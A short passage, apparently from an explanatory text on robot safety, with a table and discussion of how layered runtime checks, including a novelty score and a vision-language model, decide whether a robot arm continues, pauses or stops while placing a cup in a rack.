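| Check | Familiar cup and table | Blue mat, cup moved | Fallen rack |
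|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks | Pass | Pass | Rack tilted, so stop |
| Path check | Clear | Clear, if the mat was there from the start | Alarm, if the rack fell during the attempt |
| Novelty score | 0.12, continue | 0.47, hold | 0.36, hold |
| Vision-language model | Not needed | Permitted cloth | Rack unusable |
| Policy uncertainty | Low | Low | Low |
| Result | Cup goes into the rack | Short pause, then cup goes into the rack | Arm stops and keeps hold of the cup |

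The check on the rack determines most of the entries in the last column, and it doesn't require a model that has learned what counts as novel. If the arm blocks the camera's view of the rack, the monitor has to rely on the other checks. A rack that fell before the attempt might not trigger the path check, and then only the vision-language model would keep the arm from dropping the cup.

If somebody lays the mat across the path during an attempt, the arm will probably stop, and a person will have to restart it. The builders could let the language model dismiss path alarms too, but if it wrongly dismissed an alarm caused by a jug, the arm would hit the jug.

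Each extra check that can stop the arm may add false alarms, as with the surgical robot's two cameras. Builders therefore need to run the complete monitor on normal, legal and abnormal cases, because each part's error rate doesn't show how often the parts fail together.
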